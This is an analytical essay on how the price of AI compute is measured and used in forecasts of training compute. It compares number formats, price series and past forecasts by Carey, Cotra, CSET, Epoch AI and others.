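The table also lists the fastest 16-bit speed, assuming the GB300 is as fast as the GB200 in that format. The last column gives each gain as an annual rate over nine years.

| Measure | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹³ | 7.5 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Fastest 16-bit, FLOP/s | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 120 | about 22 | 41% |
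| Bit-operations per second | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | about 200 | about 37 | 49% |

The FP32 figure is so low because it leaves out the Tensor Cores. It is also the least certain, since Epoch AI's database gives 62 trillion FLOP/s for the closely related B200, which would make the gain per dollar only 6%. But such differences are far too small to explain the gap between 1.4 and 37.

The 22-fold gain is the most relevant for a lab that trains in 16-bit formats. The bit-operations figure is higher, probably because it uses the GB300's 4-bit speed and counts four 4-bit operations as one 16-bit operation.

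The price of running a simulation in ordinary FP32 on NVIDIA's main data-centre chips hardly fell in nine years. A dataset that stores only one speed per chip cannot show this, so each record needs a speed for every number format.

### When memory limits performance

All three measures count arithmetic, but memory often limits how much work a chip can do. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that the memory capacity of AI chips doubled about every 4 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for computing speed. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 5-fold. To keep the chip busy, a program then has to do nearly four times as many operations on each byte it reads.

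The problem is worst for inference (running a finished model), and especially for AI agents. An agent has to keep earlier instructions, documents and results available as it works. To avoid reprocessing that text at every step, the system stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it repeatedly as it produces new text.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the calculation. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The model of each chip includes its arithmetic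 speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links to other chips and support for shorter number formats.

Suppose a group of chips has 1,000 gigabytes of memory left after loading the AI model, and the cache for each request takes 10 gigabytes. The group can then serve at most 100 requests at once. If its bandwidth allows only 60 requests at an acceptable speed, the limit is 60. Doubling the chips' FLOP/s wouldn't raise either limit.

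Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, total capacity for running agents, counting all AI chips sold to date, grew 4.6 times (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while total peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. The difference came mainly from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak 8-bit speed.

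The index measures what the hardware could do in theory and doesn't account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the chip achieved about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth figure would still be correct. But if only the B300 and GB300 did, total capacity in mid-2026 would be about a quarter lower, since those chips account for 47% of it. Growth would then be roughly 3.5 times, or slightly more because the 2025 total also includes some of them.

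How a company uses its chips also matters. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform splits inference between GPUs that handle the memory-intensive part and others that handle the arithmetic. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this can get more work from the hardware without changing peak FLOP/s or bandwidth, so a list of chip specifications would not show the improvement.

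The index also gives a larger increase in compute per dollar than peak bit-operations do. According to the iXBT article, one GB300 can serve 8 times as many agent requests as an H200. At Epoch AI's prices, the GB300 costs about 1.7 times as much, so its capacity per dollar is nearly 5 times as high, while its peak bit-operations per dollar are 2.3 times as high.

For Vera Rubin, by contrast, capacity for agents per dollar improves less than 8-bit operations per dollar. According to the iXBT article, one of its GPUs should have about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity for agents. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a rack, compared with $4 million for a GB300 rack, capacity per dollar rises by only 13%. At Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million, it falls by 3%. At the same two prices, 8-bit operations per dollar rise by factors of 1.8 and 1.5.

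FLOP is still the right unit for training compute, because that is what forecasters want to predict. Memory limits belong in the utilisation figure, which should be measured on the chip in question whenever possible. Inference needs a separate measure, because a forecast based only on FLOP could miss a shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with long texts.

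### Three series instead of one

Datasets that use the same unit can still track different prices, whether the best available price, the average price buyers paid or the hourly rent. The table compares these three from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. The two purchase prices use bit-operations as the unit of compute, and the rent for the end of the period is from October 2025.

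| Series | Change in performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| Best price available (Google's TPU v6e) | +3% |
| Average price paid | +80% |
| Hourly rent (H100, one-year contract) | +21% |

The best price hardly changed because the TPU v6e was on sale throughout the year and no chip in Epoch AI's index offered better value. The 3% change comes entirely from the adjustment for inflation. The average improved quickly because buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell chips. The cost of renting an H100 fell in the same period, but the chip itself got no faster. All three figures can be correct, so their average would not describe anyone's actual costs.

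The best available price shows how fast hardware is improving and what a buyer free to choose any chip could pay, but it is a poor estimate of what most companies pay, because the best chip may be scarce or unsuitable for their software. A version of the series for companies other than Google should leave out the TPU v6e, because its price is Google's procurement cost.

A forecaster needs the average price paid to work out how much computing power a given amount of chip spending bought. The series of average prices suits the spending of the whole industry, but a company that buys an unusual mix of chips needs its own average. Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, so the series doesn't show when they were first used or when they were retired.

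The hourly rent shows how large a training run a developer can afford this year without owning chips. It is the only one of the three that responds quickly to a shortage, as it did in early 2026. The rent series should keep each chip and contract length separate, so that a change in the mix doesn't look like a change in price.

All three can come from the same set of records, but they should be published as separate series, each with its own update dates. A publisher can revise the best price whenever a new chip goes on sale and the average every quarter, but rents need updating at least monthly. Only spliced data exist for the decades before 2006, so the dataset should include the original figures and every scaling factor for that period. A researcher who finds a better ratio for one join can then recalculate the rest.

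## How forecasts of training compute use the price

Forecasters have used the price of compute in two main ways. Some forecast spending and operations per dollar separately and multiply them to get training compute. Others extend the past growth of training compute and use the price to work out when that growth will cost more than anyone can pay.

### When growth becomes unaffordable

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every three and a half months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to sustain that growth.

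He took his prices from AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*. In the fast case, the price of compute falls tenfold every four years, as it had over the long run. In the slow case, it takes 12 years, in line with recent GPU prices. The growth in cost is then the growth in compute minus the fall in price, with both in factors of ten per year:

growth in cost = growth in compute − fall in price

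Training compute that doubles every three and a half months grows tenfold every 0.97 years, or by 1.03 factors of ten a year. In the slow case, the price of compute falls by 1/12 = 0.08 factors of ten a year, so the cost of the largest experiment grows by 0.95 factors of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years. In the fast case, the cost grows tenfold every 1.28 years. Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years, which is slightly too long because he uses 0.97, the number of years tenfold growth takes, as the yearly growth rate.

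He estimated that the largest experiment to date, the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. At Google's public rent of $6.50 an hour for its chips, the final training run alone would have cost $35 million, but he assumed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that. He then set two limits on spending:

- $20 billion for a company, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google;
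- $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost at its peak.

He calculated that companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so he concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Correcting the arithmetic brings the first two limits forward by a few months.

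The trend ended before developers ran out of money to sustain it. It implied a training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2022, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which developers began using around 2024, does only about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

### Cotra's price and spending forecasts

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy profoundly. She estimated how much compute this would take from "biological anchors", such as the amount of computation in a human brain. To find out when that much compute would be affordable, she forecast prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her main assumptions:

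- In 2025, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- The price halves every 2.5 years, so operations per dollar grow by 32% a year.
- Spending on the most expensive run is $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040.
- Spending then levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year.

Operations per dollar also have an upper limit in the model, of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra based her starting price on the cost of renting a V100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of 2017, at about $1 an hour. At one-third utilisation, that gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she expected to rise by 2025.

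She chose the halving time as a compromise between the recent and longer-term trends. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, perhaps because chip manufacturing was becoming harder to improve. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology, so she did not want to extend the slower one over half a century. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain from designing chips for AI. Moving data around the chip more efficiently would contribute a factor of about three, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers a factor of about two.

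Dividing spending by the price of compute gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run in 2025. By 2040, the price halves six times, so a dollar buys 64 times as much compute and $100 billion buys about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra forecast algorithmic progress separately, assuming it would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years. Under the model, there was a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050.

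The upper limit of 10²⁴ is 2.5 million times the 2025 value. If prices halved every 2.5 years, they would reach it in about 2078. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an analysis in which the number of transistors in a given area could still grow 20- to 100-fold. Most of Cotra's gain would therefore have to come from other sources, such as cheaper manufacturing, more specialised designs or new technologies. She mentions optical computing, which calculates with light, and three-dimensional circuits.

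*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra's forecast, in which the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, is too optimistic over fifty years, and notes that she spent relatively little time on it. Cotra considered the price forecast the part of her report most likely to contain errors that an expert could already identify, and thought it much less reliable after 2040.

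### A tenfold revision without a new trend

In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a 9.5-fold increase, for three reasons. The A100, released just after her original report, offered two to three times the V100's performance per dollar. Large companies paid between a third and a half of the public rental price. Utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Multiplying these factors, using the middle of each range, gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4, which accounts for nearly all of the revision. The last two factors reflect who buys the chips and how well they use them, rather than progress in hardware.

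Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament called the XPT. Its participants included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Hadshar converted their answers into inputs for Cotra's model:

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
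| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 20% chance by 2050 instead of 46%. Slower growth in spending accounts for the largest share of the difference, but the slower fall in price is also important.

The tournament's price forecasts were for a processor's retail price at launch, while Cotra's revised figure includes the discounts that large companies get. Many superforecasters also used an outdated Wikipedia table and predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than buyers could already get.

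Hadshar compared both forecasts with Epoch AI estimates from 2023 and found them already inaccurate, though Cotra's was closer. The result depends on the type of price. Cotra's 2020 forecast was for rental prices, and in mid-2025 an H100 on a one-year contract gave about 7.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, nearly twice as much as she expected. Her 2022 figure, which is for large buyers, is close to the GB200's 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar when only the chip's cost is counted, but about twice the figure for a whole data centre. Cotra used 2020 dollars, which bought about a quarter more than 2025 dollars, so adjusting for inflation makes the rental gap somewhat larger and the data-centre gap somewhat smaller.

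Her original forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 was nonetheless close to what a cluster of 100,000 H100s can do in 90 days. Renting that cluster at the late-2024 contract rate of $2.00 an hour per GPU would cost about $430 million. She had expected more than twice that spending but only a little over half as many operations per dollar, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

At the revised price, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 12 times what the cluster can do. Cotra lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025 because technology companies' share prices had fallen. But a forecaster who switches from rental prices to a large owner's costs also needs to restate the spending on the same basis.

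### Two forecasts from 2022

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked again when the growth of training compute would become unaffordable. They assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and priced it at what Google Cloud charged to rent its TPU v3 chip. At that price, a dollar bought about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if the chip ran at peak speed.

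Their main calculation assumes that the price of compute stays constant, which some evidence supported. Amazon's GPU rental prices had not changed since at least 2017, and most of Google's had not changed since 2019. On Google Cloud, the A100 offered only 5% more FLOP/s per dollar than the V100.

That 5% is for FP32. With the 16-bit Tensor Core speeds given earlier, the A100 offered about 2.2 times as much compute per dollar at the same rents. Lohn and Musser acknowledge that developers were gaining speed from shorter number formats, but expected those gains to run out soon.

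They also tested two cases in which compute becomes cheaper. The table shows when the largest run would cost more than US GDP.

| Growth in compute per dollar | Cost exceeds US GDP |
|---|---|
| None | June 2026 |
| Doubling every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubling every two years | May 2027 |

They correctly concluded that growth in training compute would slow within two or three years, and perhaps already had. Their price assumption hardly mattered, because no plausible fall in price could offset a doubling of compute every 3.4 months.

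Lohn and Musser made a second estimate without using prices. They assumed that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year and that each lasted three years. If training compute kept following the trend, training one model by the end of 2025 would require every chip in every data centre for three years. They warned that the 35 million was probably much too high, since they had assumed that NVIDIA's data-centre chips made up the same share of its unit sales as of its revenue. Even a tenfold error would move the date by only about a year.

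Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, by Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, uses newer data in which training compute doubled about every six months. It extends that trend and assumes that growth will eventually slow to a doubling roughly every 20 months, the pace before deep learning. It does not forecast prices or spending separately.

The price helps to determine when that happens. The researchers repeated Carey's calculation with the slower growth in compute and gave a weight to each of three scenarios:

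| Scenario | Time for the price to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

The middle and bullish scenarios also include gains from specialised hardware. The slowdown is gradual in all of them:

growth = (fast growth)^*w* × (slow growth)^(1 − *w*)

The weight *w* is 1 in 2022 and falls over time. According to the text, it reaches one half on the date when the trend changes. But the published formula gives 0.61 on that date, so the slowdown comes a little later than the text implies.

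Epoch AI used 10,000 simulations to project that the largest training run would use 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 4.7 × 10²⁸ in 2030, with a range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ for 2030. The 2025 figure was probably too low, since 90 days on 100,000 H100s would produce about four times as much, which is above the top of the 2025 range, 1.4 × 10²⁶. The researchers describe these figures as extrapolations of past trends rather than their best predictions.

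### When research spending lowers the price

All of these forecasts treat the fall in price as something that happens with time. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the transition to AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, treats it as the result of research. In simplified form:

operations per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^*r*

The exponent *r* is the number of times operations per dollar double when cumulative research doubles. Davidson estimated from historical data that *r* is about five. If cumulative research grows by 7% a year, operations per dollar then grow by a factor of 1.07⁵ = 1.40, or 40% a year. If research grows by 3% a year, the gain falls to 16%.

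In Davidson's model, training compute grows because developers spend more on training runs and because the chip industry spends more on research, which lets each later dollar buy more compute. Once AI is good enough, it can also do some of that research, so the price of compute falls faster as AI improves. In Davidson's central estimates, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of intellectual tasks to all of them within a few years.

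The model can also produce a slower fall in the price of compute than past trends suggest. Chipmakers have kept fitting more transistors into the same area partly by spending more and more on research. If sales of AI chips stop growing, research budgets may stop growing too, and the price would then fall more slowly at the same time as growth in training spending slows. A forecast with a fixed halving time does not include this link.

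The exponent is hard to test because hardware improvements follow research by years, and both have grown steadily for decades. A forecaster can't easily separate the effect of more research from other changes over the same period.

### Estimating what a training run costs

Forecasts of spending start from the cost of past training runs, which developers rarely publish and others must estimate. One method multiplies the GPU-hours a run used by the price of renting GPUs in the cloud. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index used this method with Epoch AI's help. The same year, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published another method, in which they estimated what the hardware cost its owner, assigned the training run its share of that cost and added the cost of electricity.

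The method starts with the price of the chips, the rest of the servers and the network that connects them. It then estimates how much value this hardware loses during the training run. Newer chips make old ones less valuable, so how fast the hardware loses value depends on how fast price-performance improves.

The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example cost $260 million. If price-performance improves by 40% a year, a chip is worth 1/1.4 = 71% of its original value after one year and 92% after 90 days. The 90-day run would use up about $21 million of the chips' value, rather than the $16 million calculated earlier by spreading the cost evenly. Servers, networking and electricity would add to this cost.

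Using the ownership method, Cottier and colleagues estimated that hardware and energy cost about $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using the rental method, the AI Index estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Which model was more expensive therefore depends on the method. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, so the rent it charges customers is a poor guide to what the run cost.

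Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If training compute quadrupled each year over the same period, each dollar bought about 1.7 times as much compute as the year before (4 ÷ 2.4). That is faster than the growth in chips' price-performance, but the estimate is rough because the growth rates for compute and cost come from different sets of models.

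Unless stated otherwise, their estimates exclude staff, which they treat as a separate part of a model's development cost. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said a single frontier training run cost close to $1 billion that year and suggested that runs costing up to $10 billion could follow within two years. He did not say which costs he included, so his figures may not be comparable with theirs.

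More recent estimates give the cost of clusters rather than training runs. The 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a system of 100,000 H100s costs $4–5 billion, including the building and other equipment. If that cost is spread over four years, 90 days of use comes to about $280 million, compared with $430 million to rent the chips. The post also estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which uses GB200s, costs $22–28 billion.

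### Projections to 2028 and beyond

*Slowdown After 2028* takes the price of compute as an input, using an Epoch AI trend in which performance per dollar grows by 39% a year after inflation. It then checks that figure against the two clusters. The H100 system costs about $45,000 per chip, with each chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the GB200 system costs about $55,000 per chip, with each doing 2.5 × 10¹⁵. If the systems are two years apart, performance per dollar grew by about 42% a year.

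The cost of the largest system grew by a factor of 2.35 a year between the two clusters. Extending that trend gives $140 billion in 2028, which the post describes as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as unlikely unless AI becomes much more capable first. A $140 billion system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The price trend matters more in this forecast after 2028. If budgets stop growing then, training compute can grow only as fast as compute becomes cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55.

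Epoch AI's 2026 estimate weakens the check on the price. It puts a one-gigawatt data centre with about 480,000 GB200s at $38 billion, or about $79,000 per chip, which is about 44% more than the post assumes. At that price, performance per dollar would have grown by only about 19% a year if the H100 figure is right. But the H100 figure may leave out some of the same costs, in which case the growth rate would be higher.

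Other projections start with the physical supply of chips. The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, multiplies growth in chip production (about 1.65x a year) by growth in performance per chip (about 1.35x a year). It therefore projects that total AI computing power will grow about 2.2x a year, without assuming anything about the price of compute. A developer's share of that total determines how large a training run it can do.

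In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated how far power, chip production, data and communication between chips would limit training. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest limit. This approach works well during a shortage, when developers can't get more chips just by spending more, but it doesn't show whether anyone will pay for the run.

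Checking that still requires a price. The earlier calculation for a GB200 data centre gave 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If that figure grows by 40% a year for five years, a dollar buys 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 2030 run costs about $21 billion. That amount covers only the run's share of the hardware, so building the cluster would cost several times as much.

A forecast of the price itself can also combine the two approaches. Operations per dollar equal operations per unit area of silicon multiplied by the area a dollar buys. If the first grows by 25% a year and the second by 10%, operations per dollar grow by about 38% a year.

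The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projects training compute to 2042, assuming that both cost and hardware limit it. It expects rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while cheaper hardware and better algorithms make older capabilities affordable to many others.

### How the price assumptions compare with the record

The 16-bit price-performance of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs at launch is the best match for these assumptions. It grew by about 44% a year in constant dollars from 2007 to 2025. The sales-weighted index gives growth of roughly 33% to 50% a year from 2023 to 2025. The table compares both with the growth in operations per dollar that each forecast assumed.

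| Forecast | Assumed growth per year | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, slow and fast cases | 21% and 78% | too slow and too fast |
| Cotra | 32% | slightly too slow |
| XPT superforecasters | 18% | too slow |
| Lohn and Musser, main case | 0% | too slow |
| Lohn and Musser, other cases | 19% and 41% | too slow and about right |
| Epoch AI, bearish | 21% | too slow |
| Epoch AI, middle | 39% | about right |
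| Epoch AI, bullish | 78% | too fast |
| Davidson | depends on research spending | untestable so far |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 39% | about right, but only one generation of chips |

Most of the assumptions of slow improvement came from FP32 prices or from sources that included few AI chips. Cotra's 32% a year was accurate for FP32, close to the 33% that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found. She also expected gains from AI-specific designs and shorter number formats, but only as a one-time sixfold improvement.

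The CSET forecast assumed a constant price of compute, which was too pessimistic even for rented chips. In November 2026, after a year of rising rents, a B200 at the median on-demand price provided about 9.9 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per dollar at peak speed. That is about five times the forecast's figure for the TPU v3, or growth of nearly 40% a year in current dollars. The comparison is rough because the TPU price is Google's and the B200 price is a median across providers.

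Cotra's halving time applies from 2025 to 2100 and the superforecasters' from 2024 to 2050, so a few early years of data can't show whether either is right. If no later advance is comparable to Tensor Cores and shorter number formats, the assumptions of a slower price decline could still prove more accurate over the full period.

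## How much the price path changes a forecast

Forecasters have assumed anything from no growth in operations per dollar to growth of 78% a year. How much that assumption matters depends on how fast spending grows. If operations per dollar double every 1.7 years, the rate in Epoch AI's sales-weighted index, a dollar buys 2^(4/1.7) = 5.1 times as many operations after four years. If they double every 2.46 years, the FP32 rate from Epoch AI's 2022 study, it buys 3.1 times as many. If the price stays flat, it buys the same number.

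Spending that triples every year grows 81-fold in four years (3⁴), while spending that rises 50% a year grows 5.1-fold (1.5⁴). Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in compute per dollar gives the growth in training compute shown in the table.

| Price-performance | Spending triples yearly | Spending doubles yearly | Spending grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 1.7 years | 410 | 82 | 26 |
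| Doubles every 2.46 years | 250 | 49 | 16 |
| Flat | 81 | 16 | 5.1 |

The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. From that starting point, the table implies that the largest run in 2029 will use between 2.5 × 10²⁷ and 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The choice of price path changes the result by a factor of 5.1 at most, and the choice of spending path by a factor of 16.

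The delay from a slower price path also depends on how fast spending grows. If spending triples every year, a developer facing a flat price needs about a year and a half longer to reach the compute in the top row. If spending grows by 50% a year, the developer needs four years longer. Price therefore matters less than spending when budgets grow fast, but as much as spending when they grow by only about 50% a year.

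Growth in training budgets may slow gradually. In August 2026, Epoch AI described a natural expectation that AI companies' revenue growth would slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and then to 20–30%. If training budgets grew by factors of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 in successive years, they would grow 11-fold over the four years. If compute per dollar also doubled every 1.7 years, training compute would grow 57-fold. In the fourth year, cheaper compute would add about 50% to training compute, and extra spending would add only 25%.

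Both doubling times in the table are in current use. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gave 1.7 years for chips bought since 2023, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gave about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s. Choosing between them changes a four-year projection by a factor of about 1.7. The statistical uncertainty in the faster rate alone is larger, because its 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year compounds to a gain of 3.4 to 7.6 times over four years.

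### How much of recent growth came from price

Because growth factors multiply, we can compare their contributions by taking logarithms:

price's share of growth = ln(growth in operations per dollar) ÷ ln(growth in training compute)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If operations per dollar grew by 33% a year, price accounts for ln 1.33 ÷ ln 5 = 18% of that growth. At 49% a year, it accounts for 25%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is four- to sixfold a year, which widens the range for price's share to 16–29%.

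Epoch AI also estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar gives 5.2, and using 1.33 instead gives 4.7. Both are close to the fivefold growth in compute, so this check can't show which price trend is right. Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

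The growth can also be divided by what developers did with the money, which was to use more chips, train for longer and buy faster chips. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the number of chips among the ten largest models at each date, and 48% among the five largest. Utilisation seems to have contributed little. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose by about 10% a year, which would explain 7% of the growth.

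These shares don't translate directly into price and spending. A faster chip usually costs more, so only part of its extra speed is a gain per dollar. A longer run costs more if the forecaster counts rent or depreciation, but it doesn't change the cluster's purchase price, so a forecast that uses the purchase price needs a separate term for the length of the run.

That term may soon stop growing. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects growth in compute could slow after 2027 when runs stop getting longer. Its model compares the benefit of training for longer with the benefit of waiting for better chips and algorithms. In a simplified version, a developer has to finish by a fixed date and chooses the length of the run, *L*, in years:

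useful training ∝ *L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

A longer training run has more time to compute but starts earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. The best length is 1/*g*, where *g* is the continuous rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance grows by 49% a year, *g* is 1.10 + 0.40 = 1.50, and the best length is eight months. If price-performance grows by only 33% a year, the best length is just under nine months. The price path hardly affects the best length because algorithms improve much faster than price-performance.

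The fivefold growth rate is largely an extrapolation for 2026. Josh You noted in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that compute data for closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the largest runs of 2026 followed the trend.

A company's compute budget can also grow while the compute used for its final training runs falls. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of the additional money paid for experiments.

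### Spending and capacity in 2026

Company spending on compute is easier to track than spending on individual training runs. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With spending growing at these rates and operations per dollar improving by 33% to 49% a year, the companies' compute would grow four- to sixfold a year.

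Those budgets also cover running models for customers. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled. If the share for serving users rises, training compute will grow more slowly than one would predict from total spending.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than these two companies' budgets. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant. These signs may reflect a lull before the next chip generation, since NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

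Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so spending on chips must have grown by about 68% a year. Epoch AI says capital spending by the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, is growing at a similar rate, 70% a year. The match is only a partial check, because Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's unit sales from the company's revenue and chip prices.

Falling prices therefore contribute more to the growth of the industry's compute than to the growth of the largest training runs. If compute per dollar grows 33% to 49% a year, it accounts for 31% to 44% of the growth in new capacity. The price trend matters more in a forecast of world supply than in a forecast of the next few flagship models.

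Epoch AI also reports that total installed capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate.

If a laboratory's compute grows faster than the world total, its share of that total rises. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. By You's calculation, if they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

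After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep quadrupling it each year, with operations per dollar growing by 49% a year, the industry would have to increase capital spending 2.7-fold annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7.2 trillion in 2029, or to $9 trillion if operations per dollar grew by only 33% a year. You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

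Electricity is another reason to doubt that spending can triple every year for four more years. Chips have become more energy-efficient about as fast as they have become cheaper per operation, so the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI. Increasing the budget 81-fold would then take about 81 times the power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it would need over 150 gigawatts. If spending grew 50% a year instead, OpenAI would need about 10 gigawatts.

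*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports slower growth in the hardware cost of the leading system, at 1.9-fold a year. If that trend continued, the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Spending would grow 13-fold over four years, so a 3.1- to 5.1-fold gain in compute per dollar would be a substantial part of the total growth in compute.

### Why price and spending move together

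The table of four-year projections treats price and spending as independent, but buyers can bid up the price of compute when supply is limited. Suppose suppliers have 100 units to sell at $1 each. Two laboratories together buy 20 units, and everyone else buys 80. The next year, the laboratories triple their combined budget to $60, the other buyers still spend $80, and suppliers still have 100 units.

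Buyers now spend $140 on 100 units, so the price rises to $1.40. The laboratories get 43 units, which is 2.1 times as many as before instead of three times. The other buyers get 57. A forecaster who held the price at $1 would overestimate the laboratories' compute by 40%. If suppliers delivered 120 units, the price would be $1.17 and the laboratories would get 51.

More generally, suppose supply rises by *k*% whenever the price rises by 1%. Then:

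growth in compute = (growth in total spending)^(*k* ÷ (1 + *k*))

If *k* is 0, doubling total spending buys no additional compute. If *k* is 1, it buys 1.4 times as much, and if *k* is 4, it buys 1.7 times as much. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *k* for AI chips, though *k* is surely lower over a few months than over several years.

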